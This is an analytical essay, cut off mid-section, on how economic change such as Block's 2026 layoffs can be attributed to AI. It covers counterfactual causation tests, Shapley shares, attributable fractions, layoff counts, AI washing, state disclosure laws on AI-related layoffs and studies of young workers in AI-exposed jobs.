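# Attributing Economic, Energy, Medical and Scientific Change to AI Systems: Cases and Criteria

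## What it means to say that an AI system caused a change

Attribution is the claim that a stated cause produced a stated change, or a stated share of it. Employers now name artificial intelligence (AI) as the reason for layoffs, economists look for its effects in growth figures, and mathematicians argue over how much credit it deserves for a proof. Every attribution depends on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the supposed cause. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so people have to estimate it or argue for it. Philosophers, lawyers and epidemiologists (who study the causes of disease in populations) worked on this problem long before anyone raised it about AI, and they developed most of the useful tools.

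### Did AI cause the layoffs at Block?

On February 26, 2026, Block, the American company behind the payment services Square and Cash App, announced that it was cutting more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. *Block lays off nearly half its staff because of AI* (Maruf, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders the reason was "intelligence tools". Whether AI caused these layoffs depends on what one compares them with, which AI one means, and how many of the 4,000 jobs one expects it to account for.

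How much of a change is attributed to AI depends on the baseline, which is the assumed or estimated course of events without AI. If we assume Block would otherwise have kept all its staff, AI accounts for every lost job. But Block had only 3,835 employees at the end of 2019, and Maruf counts it among the companies that swelled during the pandemic. According to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026), the company had also been restructuring since 2024, with rolling job cuts, while its share price lagged. If we assume those cuts would have continued without AI, then AI accounts only for the difference between what Block did and what it would have done anyway, and outsiders have no good way of knowing how large that difference is.

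Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, answered the charge of over-hiring by citing gross profit per employee. She told Estrada (2026), in *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*, that it had stayed near $500,000 through the years of rapid hiring, then rose to about $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. The 2026 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that had simply employed too many people could show the same doubling. Cutting 40% of the staff immediately raises any per-employee ratio by two thirds, and adding the 18% growth in gross profit that Block forecast brings $1 million to almost $2 million. The earlier rise is more interesting because it came before the big cut, though Block's headcount had by then already fallen from a peak of around 13,000.

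As for the number of jobs, Dorsey later described an exercise in which Block's leaders worked out the minimum number of people they needed to keep the service running, satisfy regulators and grow. A company that does this for the first time may well find surplus jobs with or without AI. The resulting total combines work that AI tools could take over with work that nobody needed to do.

### Which AI?

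A claim can attribute a change to AI as a technology, to one model, or to one deployment of a model. This is the claim's level of attribution. A deployment is a model used in a particular place. An AI system is the deployed model together with the tools, instructions and people through which it does its work.

Block's executives referred to all of these. Dorsey's letter was about AI in general. Ahuja pointed to a deployment, the in-house agent goose, which Block had used for about 18 months. Goose uses large language models to carry out tasks such as drafting emails and automating workflows. In April, *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (Burleigh, 2026) traced the decision to particular models. By this account, Dorsey and his colleagues tried tools such as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3 over the holidays at the end of 2025, found them much more powerful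 than before, and went from exploring the idea to carrying it out within three weeks.

The claim that AI caused a change gets weaker when it is narrowed to a particular model. Without any AI, Block would have had to find a quite different way to do the work of 4,000 people, or do without it, but without Opus 4.6 it would still have had Codex 5.3. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, the same day that OpenAI announced its rival in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). *Claude Opus 4.6*, a profile by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models, gives Opus 4.6 a general capability score of 156, against 157 for a model OpenAI released the previous December and 153 for one Google released in November. If a rival's model would have done the same work a month later, Opus 4.6 was at most necessary for the work to get done that month.

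The dates are also a problem, because both models came out after the holidays in which they supposedly changed Dorsey's mind. Perhaps Block had early access, or perhaps somebody mixed up the version numbers and the previous models made the impression. The discrepancy could invalidate a claim that Opus 4.6 caused the change, but it hardly matters if the claim is about AI as a technology.

A deployment is sometimes harder to replace than a model. Block could have switched goose to a different language model fairly easily, but a company cannot immediately acquire staff who have worked with an agent for 18 months or managers who have learned what to trust it with. A narrow claim that a deployment caused a change can therefore hold if whoever makes it shows that the substitute would have come later or worked less well. The deployment's effect is then the delay or shortfall it avoided, which is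 usually much smaller than the whole change.

Broad claims are weak for a different reason, because it is hard to say what would have happened without AI. We can imagine Block using a different model, but imagining it without any AI means also changing its competitors, investors and share price, which had all been reacting to AI for years. AI in this broad sense can also lead to job cuts through the budget, when a company dismisses people to pay for computing, even if no model ever does their work. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts announced job cuts, told CBS News in *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) that whether or not AI replaces individual jobs, "the money for those roles is" being replaced.

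### The but-for test and where it fails

The usual way to test a causal claim is to ask whether the effect would have happened but for the supposed cause. Courts in Britain, the United States and the Commonwealth use this but-for test more than any other, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. The test is appealing because people who ask about causes usually want to know what made a difference.

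Applying this test is harder. In a hypothetical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody destroys the life preserver on a tug, and a crewman then falls overboard and drowns. To decide whether destroying the preserver caused his death, we have to judge whether anyone would have thrown it in time and far enough. We also have to decide what would have replaced the cause we remove. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, give the example of a driver going ten miles an hour over the limit. Without the speeding, the driver might have been going slower, or might have been playing golf. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the real one, with just enough altered to remove the cause. Judges do something similar in practice, but two people who accept the rule can still disagree about which world is closest. For Block, it might be a world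 in which goose runs on an older model, or one in which Block bought a competitor's agent instead of building goose.

The test also counts too many things as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Henry VIII's obesity among the probable necessary conditions of England's defeat of the Spanish Armada. Block could not have made these layoffs without the invention of the transistor, but nobody calls that invention the cause. John Stuart Mill thought that there was no scientific basis for singling out one condition as "the" cause, and that people choose one to suit their purposes. This seems right, so somebody who says "AI caused it" has usually chosen AI from among many conditions to suit a purpose.

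More seriously for AI, the but-for test misses causes that nearly everyone recognises. This happens in cases of overdetermination, where several causes were each enough to produce the result. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The house would still have burned without one of them, so on the but-for test neither fire caused the loss. The same problem would arise if, in February 2026, Block's tools and its lagging share price were each enough to persuade its board to cut 4,000 jobs. The board would still have made the cut without one of them, so on the but-for test neither would count as a cause of the layoffs.

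Pre-emption occurs when one sufficient cause produces an effect before another can, as when a fire burns down a house that a second fire would have destroyed later. Suppose a company adopts a translation model in March and closes its translation department, but a rival model due in April would have led it to do the same. The March model fails the but-for test, because the department would have been gone by summer in any case. Yet the March model, not its rival, plainly caused the closure.

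One solution is to describe the effect more exactly. The department would not have closed *in March* without the March model, so the model was necessary if the date is part of the effect. Lawyers have a similar rule that a cause must make its effect happen earlier. Wright and Puppe object that freely adding details can make anything a cause. For example, if the description of an injury includes the victim's hat, the hat becomes necessary to the injury. This is a good objection, but it does not rule out all dates. People care about the date when the claimed benefit of AI is speed, as with a drug that reaches patients a year early. The description should be fixed before anyone looks for the cause.

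### A necessary element of a sufficient set

A more thorough repair drops the requirement that a cause be necessary for the effect. Under the NESS test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect, even if other sets were also sufficient. Wright and Puppe credit the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré with first applying the idea to single events. John Mackie popularized a similar analysis in philosophy, and Richard Wright developed the test under its present name in the 1980s.

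In the case of the merging fires, the first fire, oxygen, dry fuel along its path and a house were all actually present, and together they were enough to destroy the house without the second fire. Without the first fire, the other conditions in that set would not have burned anything, so the first fire was a necessary element of a sufficient set and therefore a cause. The same reasoning makes the second fire a cause. But if one fire arrives after the house has burned down, its set lacks a house to burn, so that fire is not a cause.

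Every condition in the set must actually have been present. Wright and Puppe describe a victim who drinks a lethal dose of poison with no antidote but is beheaded before it takes effect. The poison did not cause her death, although it would have. Similarly, showing that Block had overhired and that its shares were lagging does not show that these things caused the layoffs. The rest of the set must also be shown to have been in place, including a board ready to approve a cut of that size on those grounds. Burleigh mentions a detailed note in which Dorsey set out the decision for the board. Such a note would probably be better evidence than a letter to shareholders, since its readers had to approve the plan.

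Halpern and Pearl stated a related definition mathematically in *Causes and Explanations*, and *Causal Repair of Learning-enabled Cyber-physical Systems* (2023) restates it. The definition models a situation as a set of variables that depend on one another. A candidate is a cause if it and the outcome both occurred, changing it would change the outcome under a suitable setting of the other variables, and no smaller part of it meets these two conditions. Whether something counts as a cause therefore depends on which variables the model includes. Halpern and Hitchcock examined what makes a model appropriate in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011).

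Both approaches still require general knowledge about which conditions are sufficient for which outcomes. Physics supplies that knowledge for fires, but no comparable law exists for company boards, and most claims about AI in the economy are like claims about boards. The NESS test also counts any contribution as a cause, however small, so it shows whether AI was a cause but not how much of the change AI produced.

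### Why shares need not add up

Suppose a research institute produces 100 units of output a year with neither AI nor extra funding. It would produce 130 with AI alone, 120 with the funding alone, and 180 with both, a gain of 80. Removing only AI would then cut output to 120, a loss of 60, and removing only the funding would cut it to 130, a loss of 50. Treating these losses as shares of the gain would attribute 75% of it to AI and 62.5% to the funding, a total of 137.5%.

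The measurements are correct. AI alone adds 30 units and funding alone adds 20, and the remaining 30 appear only when the institute has both. Removing either one eliminates those 30, so adding the two losses counts them twice, while adding up what each contributes alone leaves them out.

| Way of measuring | AI | Funding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when one removes it | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Gain when one adds it alone | 30 | 20 | 50 |
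| Shapley split | 45 | 35 | 80 |

Overdetermination produces the opposite error. If AI and funding could each have raised output to 180 alone, removing just one would not reduce output, so the two losses would add up to zero.

The split in the last row uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. The method adds contributors one at a time, records how much each adds to the total, and averages those amounts over all possible orders. AI adds 30 if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, an average of 45. Funding adds 20 if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, an average of 35. These averages do sum to 80.

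The method's result depends on the assumption that every order deserves equal weight. With two contributors, this means splitting the joint 30 units in half. Someone could reasonably object that the funding had been in place for years before AI was introduced, and so credit AI with 60 units and funding with 20. The method also requires the output for every combination of contributors, including combinations nobody has observed.

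The shares also depend on how one lists the contributors. If we divide "AI" into a model and the in-house software that puts it to use, each useless without the other, the same calculation gives the model 25, the software 25 and the funding 30. AI's combined share rises from 45 to 50 and funding's falls from 35 to 30, though nothing about the institute has changed. So the choice of level affects the shares as well as the answer to whether AI was a cause at all.

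### From many cases to one

Where there are many similar cases, epidemiologists compare how often the outcome occurs with the cause and without it. The attributable fraction is

attributable fraction = 1 − (risk without the cause ÷ risk with the cause).

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 workers at companies that adopt AI lose their jobs within a year, and that 60 of every 1,000 would have lost them if the same companies had not adopted it. The fraction of the risk attributable to adoption is 1 − 0.06/0.10, or 40%. Climate scientists use the same quantity to attribute heatwaves to climate change.

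The 60 is the difficult number to estimate. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* defines the risk without the cause as the risk that would remain if one intervened to set the cause to its baseline value. The risk at companies that happened not to adopt AI may be different. If companies that had over-hired were also quicker to adopt AI, over-hiring is a confounder, a third factor that is associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome and so can make it look as if one caused the other. Empirical economists put much of their work into dealing with confounders, for instance by comparing how two groups change over time (difference-in-differences).

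Even a perfect baseline would not justify concluding that a particular dismissed worker has a 40% chance of having lost the job because of AI. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls the equivalent step in medicine a common fallacy. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins explained why in 1988 by distinguishing excess cases, which would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure contributed to the disease occurring when it did. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* notes that every excess case is an etiologic case, but in some etiologic cases the person would have fallen ill later anyway and the exposure only brought the date forward.

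In the example, at least 40 of the 100 lost jobs are excess cases. The other 60 might have been lost in March because of AI, when without it they would have lasted until November. If that is true of all 60, AI was a cause in all 100 cases. For a worker picked at random from the 100, the chance that AI was a cause is therefore between 40% and 100%, and the yearly totals cannot narrow that range. *Causal models in epidemiology* concludes more generally that standard methods tend to understate, by an unknown amount, the share of cases in which the exposure played a part.

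The attributable fraction can be zero even when the exposure hastened every death among the exposed. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives a hypothetical example with two exposed people, A and B, each of whom has an unexposed twin. A dies early because of the exposure, A's twin dies later but still within the study, and B and B's twin both survive. By the end, one person in two has died in each group, so the attributable fraction based on those risks is zero. Much the same could happen with AI and office jobs if AI mostly brings forward redundancies that would have happened anyway before the study ended.

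Fractions for different causes also need not sum to 100%, for the same reason that the institute's losses did not. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes how people took a figure of about 25% for the major risk factors for breast cancer to mean that known causes leave 75% of the disease unexplained. Subtracting in this way is valid only if the causes do not act together. If AI accounts for 40% of the job losses, interest rates and other causes may still account for more than 60%.

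### Cause, responsibility and credit

Even if goose was among the causes of Block's layoffs, neither goose nor the engineers who built it would necessarily be responsible for them. Dorsey and his board chose the cuts, and could have kept the staff and aimed for more output. Wright and Puppe complain that lawyers have long used "cause" both for what happened and for who should answer for it, and they would keep the word for what happened. *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (Wright 2021) distinguishes natural causation from legal responsibility, and both from the liability that a court finally imposes.

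Causation and responsibility are easy to confuse, partly because both can involve a counterfactual. A court may find that someone caused an injury but limit their responsibility because the victim would almost certainly have suffered the same loss anyway from something that was nobody's fault. This resembles the but-for test, but it is a rule about what people owe one another. An employer who says "we would have had to let these people go regardless" may mean that AI did not cause the layoffs, or that it did but left nobody worse off. Evidence against one of these claims does not necessarily count against the other.

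Credit often differs from causal share. Scientists give most of the credit for a result to whoever publishes it first, and little to a colleague who finds it independently a month later, however good the work. Funders get a line of thanks, even when there would have been no result without their money. In the institute's case, the funding has a Shapley share of 35 out of 80, but no journal would list the funder as an author for that. Companies also credit their own products. OpenAI wrote that GPT‑5.3‑Codex was its first model that was ["instrumental in creating itself"]. That may be fair as credit, but turning it into a causal share would require an estimate of how much later the team would have finished the model without its help.

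## Mass layoffs: what employers say and what disclosure laws ask

The most widely quoted figures on AI and layoffs in the United States come from announcements like Block's. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, adds up the job cuts that American employers announce each month and sorts them by the reason each employer gives. By the end of November 2026, employers had cited AI for 142,393 of the 692,510 cuts announced that year, or 21%, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). At the same point in 2025, they had cited it for 54,694 cuts, according to the firm's *Challenger Report* (2025).

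### How Challenger counts job cuts

The firm counts job cuts from individual announcements. It tracked nearly 450 announcements in October 2025, according to its *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025). It sorts the cuts into categories such as market and economic conditions, closings, restructuring and bankruptcy, and it added AI as a category in 2023.

Challenger seems to assign each job cut to only one reason. Financial Express' *US job cuts plunge 40%* (2026) lists the ten main reasons for the first half of 2026, which account for 430,225 of 443,604 cuts. If Challenger counted a cut once for every reason behind it, the sum would probably exceed the total. Employers rarely have just one reason, so this method leaves out much of why they cut jobs. The categories also overlap, because "restructuring" describes what a company did while "AI" describes why. A company that reorganizes around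 AI could be counted under either, depending on how it words its press release.

AI's share of announced job cuts rose from 4.7% in the first eleven months of 2025 to 21% in 2026, while total cuts fell. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts the fall at 41%, from 1,170,821 in the 2025 period. Government cuts fell by 92%. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had accounted for 293,753 planned layoffs in 2025, according to the *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). A smaller total raises AI's share even if employers cite AI no more than before, but that explains little of this rise. If employers had again attributed 54,694 cuts to AI in 2026, its share would have risen only to 7.9%. Instead, they attributed 2.6 times as many cuts to AI, while cuts for all other reasons fell by half. These totals give no sign that AI has raised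 overall layoffs, though they might have fallen further without it.

The monthly figures vary widely. Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts* (2026) reports that the share of cuts attributed to AI rose from 7% in January to almost 40% in May. Employers cited AI for fewer than 20,000 cuts from July to October combined. Interfax's *Число увольнений в компаниях США в январе-ноябре упало до минимума* (2026) puts the figure for November alone at 20,992. By October, market and economic conditions had overtaken AI as the leading reason for the year's cuts, according to The Business Times' *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026).

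A few large announcements probably drive the monthly swings in Challenger's count of job cuts attributed to AI, since AI's ability to do office work is unlikely to have collapsed in July and recovered in November. The February count was about 4,800, and Block accounted for most of it if Challenger attributed that company's cut to AI.

Challenger's count is good evidence of what employers are willing to say in public, which has clearly changed since 2024, when they cited AI for only 12,742 cuts. It is weaker evidence of their motives, and weaker still of what AI did. An announced cut may also be years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Conversely, Challenger misses companies that quietly leave posts empty, because they announce nothing. These errors push the count in opposite directions, and nobody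 knows which is larger.

People who repeat the figures often treat the reasons employers give for layoffs as the causes. In its November 2025 report, Challenger, Gray & Christmas moved within a few lines from cuts for which employers "cited" AI to cuts for which AI "is responsible". A California legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), then stated that AI "was responsible for" 54,836 announced layoffs in 2025, although that number counts layoffs for which employers cited AI.

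SkillSyncer, another layoff tracker, had recorded 267 layoff events by July 1, 2026, and AI or automation was explicitly cited as a contributing cause in 56% of them, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). Challenger's share for the first half of the year was 23%, but the two figures are compatible because SkillSyncer counts events rather than jobs, includes other automation, and accepts AI as one cause among several.

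### AI washing and real displacement

AI washing means citing AI as the reason for a decision that a company made for other reasons. Crediting AI lets a company present a layoff as preparation for the future instead of admitting that it made a mistake by hiring too many people. Investors can also reward a move toward AI. In an extreme case reported by CBS News, shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose about 600% after it announced plans to move from footwear toward AI. Other executives will have noticed that rise, although Allbirds was changing its business rather than explaining a layoff.

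The California committee cites a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers by the careers site Resume.org, in which 59% said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". These managers tailored their explanations to their audience, but they did not necessarily invent the reason, so the survey does not mean that 59% of AI layoffs are fake. Fabian Stephany, who studies labor markets at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Outlook Business that he doubted whether current layoffs came from true efficiency gains, and thought companies were using AI "to make good excuses".

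The consultancy Oxford Economics argued in January 2026 that some firms were presenting layoffs as good news. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should be growing faster, and Oxford Economics saw no such acceleration. This is a good argument against mass replacement but a weak one against individual announcements. Even the 142,393 cuts of 2026 come to less than one in a thousand American jobs, so AI could have caused all of them without a visible effect on national productivity. The research firm Forrester said, also in January, that many companies announcing AI layoffs had no mature AI application ready to take over the work, which bears more directly on the companies' own claims. But such a company might be sincerely betting on AI rather than using it as an excuse.

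In some cases, AI does seem to have taken over work. A coalition of unions told the California committee that Salesforce, a business software company, had laid off 4,000 customer support staff and had said that AI now did up to half of the company's work. Neither source is neutral, since the unions were campaigning for a disclosure law and the "half" is Salesforce's own figure. Still, a company can count how many customer support queries its software resolves without a person, which makes the claim more plausible than a general remark about efficiency.

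The industry figures are harder to interpret. Technology companies announced 16% more job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier, although the national total fell. These companies adopted AI tools early, but many had also over-hired during the pandemic, and some are spending very large sums on data centers. Any of these could explain the increase. Payroll and unemployment records allow a better test because they do not depend on what employers say.

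### Four things that people call an AI layoff

Part of the disagreement comes from using one label for four different things.

Sometimes a company lays off staff because an AI system it has already deployed now handles their tasks. Without that deployment, somebody would still be doing the job. The company can support this claim with records that predate the layoffs, such as the number of support cases closed without a human agent.

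In other cases the company only expects AI to do the work. In March 2026, Reuters reported in an article cited by the California committee that Meta was planning layoffs that could affect 20% or more of its staff, partly to prepare for greater efficiency from AI-assisted workers. Here the cause is a belief about AI, even if the tools later disappoint. Rehiring a year later would show that the managers were mistaken, but they could still have held that belief when they cut the jobs.

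A company may also cut staff to pay for AI. The same report gave this as Meta's other purpose, and the committee describes Oracle's layoff of 30,000 people in late March as a way to fund its AI infrastructure. The cause of such cuts is AI as a technology, not any deployment of it. Oracle's net job loss over the fiscal year was smaller, at 21,000. Its annual filing shows the workforce falling from 162,000 to 141,000.

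Finally, AI may be a pretext, meaning that the company would have made the same cuts without it and Challenger would have listed them under another reason. Outsiders can rarely prove this. The best evidence would be internal plans for the same cuts that predate any serious use of AI.

Most large layoffs probably mix several of these, and sometimes people other than the employer attribute the cuts to AI. Amazon said it needed its 16,000 cuts in January 2026 to make decisions faster, but the committee lists them among layoffs that companies have linked to AI.

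### Why nobody in New York ticked the box

Under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, larger employers must give 60 days' written notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. Several states have stricter versions. In January 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, told the state's labor department to collect more information from employers filing these notices, and in March the department added a checkbox. Employers must now indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and, if so, name the technology.

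National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), published in May, reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year and none ticked the box. Giella repeated the finding in December, but only for the year after the change, so it does not cover what employers have filed since.

None of the 160 filers ticked the box, so either automation played a part in very few of these layoffs or employers did not report it. If one filer in twenty had automated jobs away and all had answered honestly, the chance of seeing no ticks would be less than one in 3,000. At one filer in fifty, it would still be only about 4%. This result is not directly comparable with Challenger's 21%, which is a share of jobs rather than of employers and covers the whole country. A handful of technology companies could produce a large national figure while making up few of New York's filers. Still, the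 gap is striking, and the incentives on each side would produce one even if AI layoffs were common.

An executive who mentions AI to investors may lift the share price without giving a number or naming a product, but an employer gains nothing by ticking the box on the WARN form. It has to name the technology, and it gives unions, journalists and legislators a statement to quote. It might also have feared a tax, because State Senator Michelle Hinchey's first proposal on AI and jobs, in 2025, included one on companies that replaced workers with AI. She later removed it. Leaving the box blank carried little risk, because the legislature had not amended the WARN statute to match the form and employers could doubt whether they had to answer. They could also wonder what counted as automation, and whether the department meant a contributing cause or the only one. Michael Goldfarb, an employment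 lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

The two statements can also both be true. A chief executive's letter to shareholders describes the company's plans over several years, while a WARN notice covers particular people at a particular site. If the company only expects AI to do the work, or needs the money for computing, a cautious lawyer could truthfully leave the box blank.

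### How the laws word the cause

California's Senate Bill 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, requires more than a checkbox. It applies to employers that already have to give notice under the state's own WARN law, which covers sites with 75 or more staff that close, relocate or lay off at least 50 people within 30 days. Under the text reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), these employers have a new duty when AI or other automated technology "replacing or automating employment positions" has caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part". They must report how many layoffs are substantially due to that replacement, in which occupations and places, and which job functions the technology will take over. They must also state at the top of the notice that it concerns a technology displacement.

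The legislators struggled to word the causal requirement. Successive drafts required employers to report a halt in hiring if it was "due to" AI, then "directly and primarily due to" it, and then "caused in whole by" it. By the summer of 2026, the last wording also covered layoffs. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association opposed to the bill, objected that this made the reporting duty depend on a fact "nearly impossible to establish", and cited New York's record as proof. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that a layoff would probably never be due to AI alone, and had the standard widened.

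The objection was right about "in whole". Every layoff also depends on budgets, board decisions and market conditions, so taken literally the phrase would have covered nothing. New York's record is weak support for the objection, though, because the department there asked only whether technology had *contributed*, and employers reported nothing even under that much looser test. Some layoffs can meet California's final wording, but the law does not define "substantial", a word that courts have long argued over.

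Giella gives July 2027 as the start date of the California law, while National Law Review (2026) gives January 1, 2027. The January date is almost certainly right, because the enacted text contains no delayed start date and a California statute without one ordinarily takes effect on the January 1 after the legislative session. National Law Review advises employers to have their legal, personnel, technology and communications teams coordinate so that their notices match what they say elsewhere. If employers follow this advice, some will disclose AI's role in their notices and others will stop mentioning AI to investors. Challenger's figure for California could then fall even if the number of jobs lost to AI stays the same.

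Connecticut requires employers to disclose a looser link between layoffs and AI. Since October 1, 2026, an employer that files a federal WARN notice with the state has had to disclose whether the layoffs are "related to" its use of AI "or another technological change", under section 26 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026). Lawyers writing in National Law Review take "related to" to mean that technology was a contributing factor. The full phrase is broad enough to cover both cuts made to pay for AI and cuts that follow from an ordinary new machine. Unless the labor commissioner designs the form to separate these cases, a "yes" will not show which one applies. The act also commissions a University of Connecticut study that will, among other things, assess the available methods for tracking layoffs associated with AI.

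New York's legislature passed a more ambitious bill, the AI Labor Information Act, in June 2026. It would cover businesses in the state with more than 50 employees and all publicly traded ones. Every year they would have to estimate how many employees they had displaced "in whole or in part" because of their use of AI, how many they had hired, whose hours had gone up or down, and how many posts they had left empty. Employers that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $500 a day. Of these rules, it is the only one that clearly requires employers to report gains as well as losses, and they would have to report even without a mass layoff. Estimating displacement would be the hardest part, because employers would have to estimate what their staffing would have been without AI.

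*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reports that Hochul had not signed the act by early September, when lawmakers were pressing her to do so. In November she acted on 61 bills and vetoed 21, including one that would have required generative AI systems to carry warnings about accuracy, according to Clark (2026), in *Full list*. Giella's December 3 survey of state rules mentions the New York checkbox but not the act, which is weak evidence that the act was still not law.

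The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act is also only a bill. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026. Under the bill, the Department of Labor would collect figures on AI-related layoffs from companies and federal agencies and publish the results. Those results would depend heavily on how Congress defined "AI-related".

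Few of these rules would help anyone attribute layoffs to a particular model. A July draft of the California bill would have made employers identify whoever "developed, sold, or leased" the product. The enacted law requires only the "specific category or type" of technology, so an employer could presumably write "customer service chatbot" without naming the company behind it. Connecticut does not require even the category or type. New York's form asks for the name of the technology, but only from employers who tick the box. The AI Labor Information Act covers the tasks AI performs and the purposes it serves. The automation displacement protection act, a separate New York measure that was still a proposal in May, would require employers to identify the vendor.

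California is also trying a method that does not rely on employers' explanations, so employers cannot distort the data by choosing a flattering reason. In May 2026 Newsom ordered the state's employment department to build a public dashboard of AI's effects on jobs from unemployment insurance data. The resulting California AI-Unemployment Tracker uses benefit claims, according to Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026). These claims do not show whether AI caused a job loss, so analysts have to infer its role from patterns across occupations and industries. The data also leave out people who never claim benefits and graduates who were never hired.

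### One layoff of 1,000 posts

Suppose a company cuts 1,000 jobs: 150 because AI now does the work, 350 to pay for AI, and the remaining 500 because it had hired too many people. Each of the measures above would record this event differently.

| Measure | Test | What it would record |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger count | The employer's public reason | 1,000 or 0 |
| New York notice form | Technology "contributed" | A tick or a blank, with no division of the 1,000 |
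| California SB 951 | "In whole or in substantial part" | 150, or nothing |
| Connecticut act | "Related to" AI or other technological change | Yes, without a number |
| New York AI Labor Information Act (if signed) | "In whole or in part" | Between 150 and 500 |
| California tracker | None | Up to 1,000 benefit claims, without reasons |

Challenger's figure depends on the reason the company gives in its press release. None of the 1,000 job cuts are attributed to AI if the company blames the economy, but if it blames AI, all of them probably are, including the 500 that had nothing to do with it.

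In California, the employer would not have to report the 350 jobs cut to pay for data centers, because those cuts are not "replacing or automating" anybody's position. It should report the 150, but it might argue that AI caused only 15% of the layoff and that 15% is not a substantial part. One could reply that AI was the whole cause of those 150 job losses, which are three times the number that makes a mass layoff. The text allows both readings.

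The range for the New York act comes from uncertainty about the 350 workers. One can say they lost their jobs partly because of the company's use of AI if it buys AI tools for its own staff, but that is much harder to say if it builds data centers and rents them to others. The proposed federal law would raise the same difficulty unless Congress settled it in the definition.

If we apply the but-for test instead, AI as a technology accounts for 500 of the lost posts, and the company's deployment of it for 150. These figures are correct only if the three groups don't overlap. If 100 of the 150 people whose work AI now does were in overstaffed teams, and the company would have dismissed them anyway, the but-for figures drop to 400 and 50, although AI still does the work of 150 people. Challenger, the three states and the tracker could all record the same thing as before, because nobody has required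 the company to list the posts it would have cut without AI.

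## Young workers in AI-exposed jobs: what employment records can show

If an AI system can draft the reports and fix the simple bugs that a company used to give to new graduates, the company can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off, so the change won't appear in layoff counts. Economists look for this effect in payroll records, unemployment claims and household surveys by comparing jobs that AI could affect a great deal with jobs it could barely affect.

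### How the comparison works

Most of these studies start from an AI exposure score, which estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could affect. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published the most widely used scores in 2024. For each task listed under an American occupation, they judged whether a large language model, or software built on one, could substantially reduce the time it takes. An occupation's score is roughly the share of its tasks that meet this test. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 0.278 for bakers, 0.333 for registered nurses and 0.432 for lawyers. Computing and mathematical occupations average 0.741, and construction occupations average 0.069.

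Researchers then pick a date, usually November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. They compare how employment changed across that date in more and less exposed occupations, a method known as difference-in-differences:

effect = (exposed jobs after − exposed jobs before) − (less exposed jobs after − less exposed jobs before).

The subtraction inside each bracket removes lasting differences between the groups, such as one being larger. Subtracting one bracket from the other removes anything that changed both groups equally, such as a slowdown that cut hiring everywhere. The result is the effect of AI only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Researchers can't check this assumption for the years after the date, because it concerns what would have happened without AI, but they can check whether the groups changed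 in the same way before the date. If they did not, the assumption is doubtful. Even if they did, some other event could still have hit exposed jobs harder at about the same time.

The scores measure what AI could do, whether or not anybody uses it for that. They also don't account for changes in demand. If AI makes software cheaper to write, customers may order so much more of it that companies need more programmers.

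Researchers also usually keep an occupation's exposure score fixed while the work changes. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored more than 9 million American job postings individually. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, 52% of the decline came from employers advertising different jobs, and 39.5% from employers listing different tasks for the same kind of job. A fixed score misses those changes in tasks. Job advertisements only loosely reflect what people do at work, so the exact split deserves little weight, but a software developer in 2026 clearly need not do the same work as one in 2022.

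### The payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, is the study behind most of the debate. It follows millions of workers month by month, using records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. The economists revised the study in August 2026 with data up to June, and summarized the results in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

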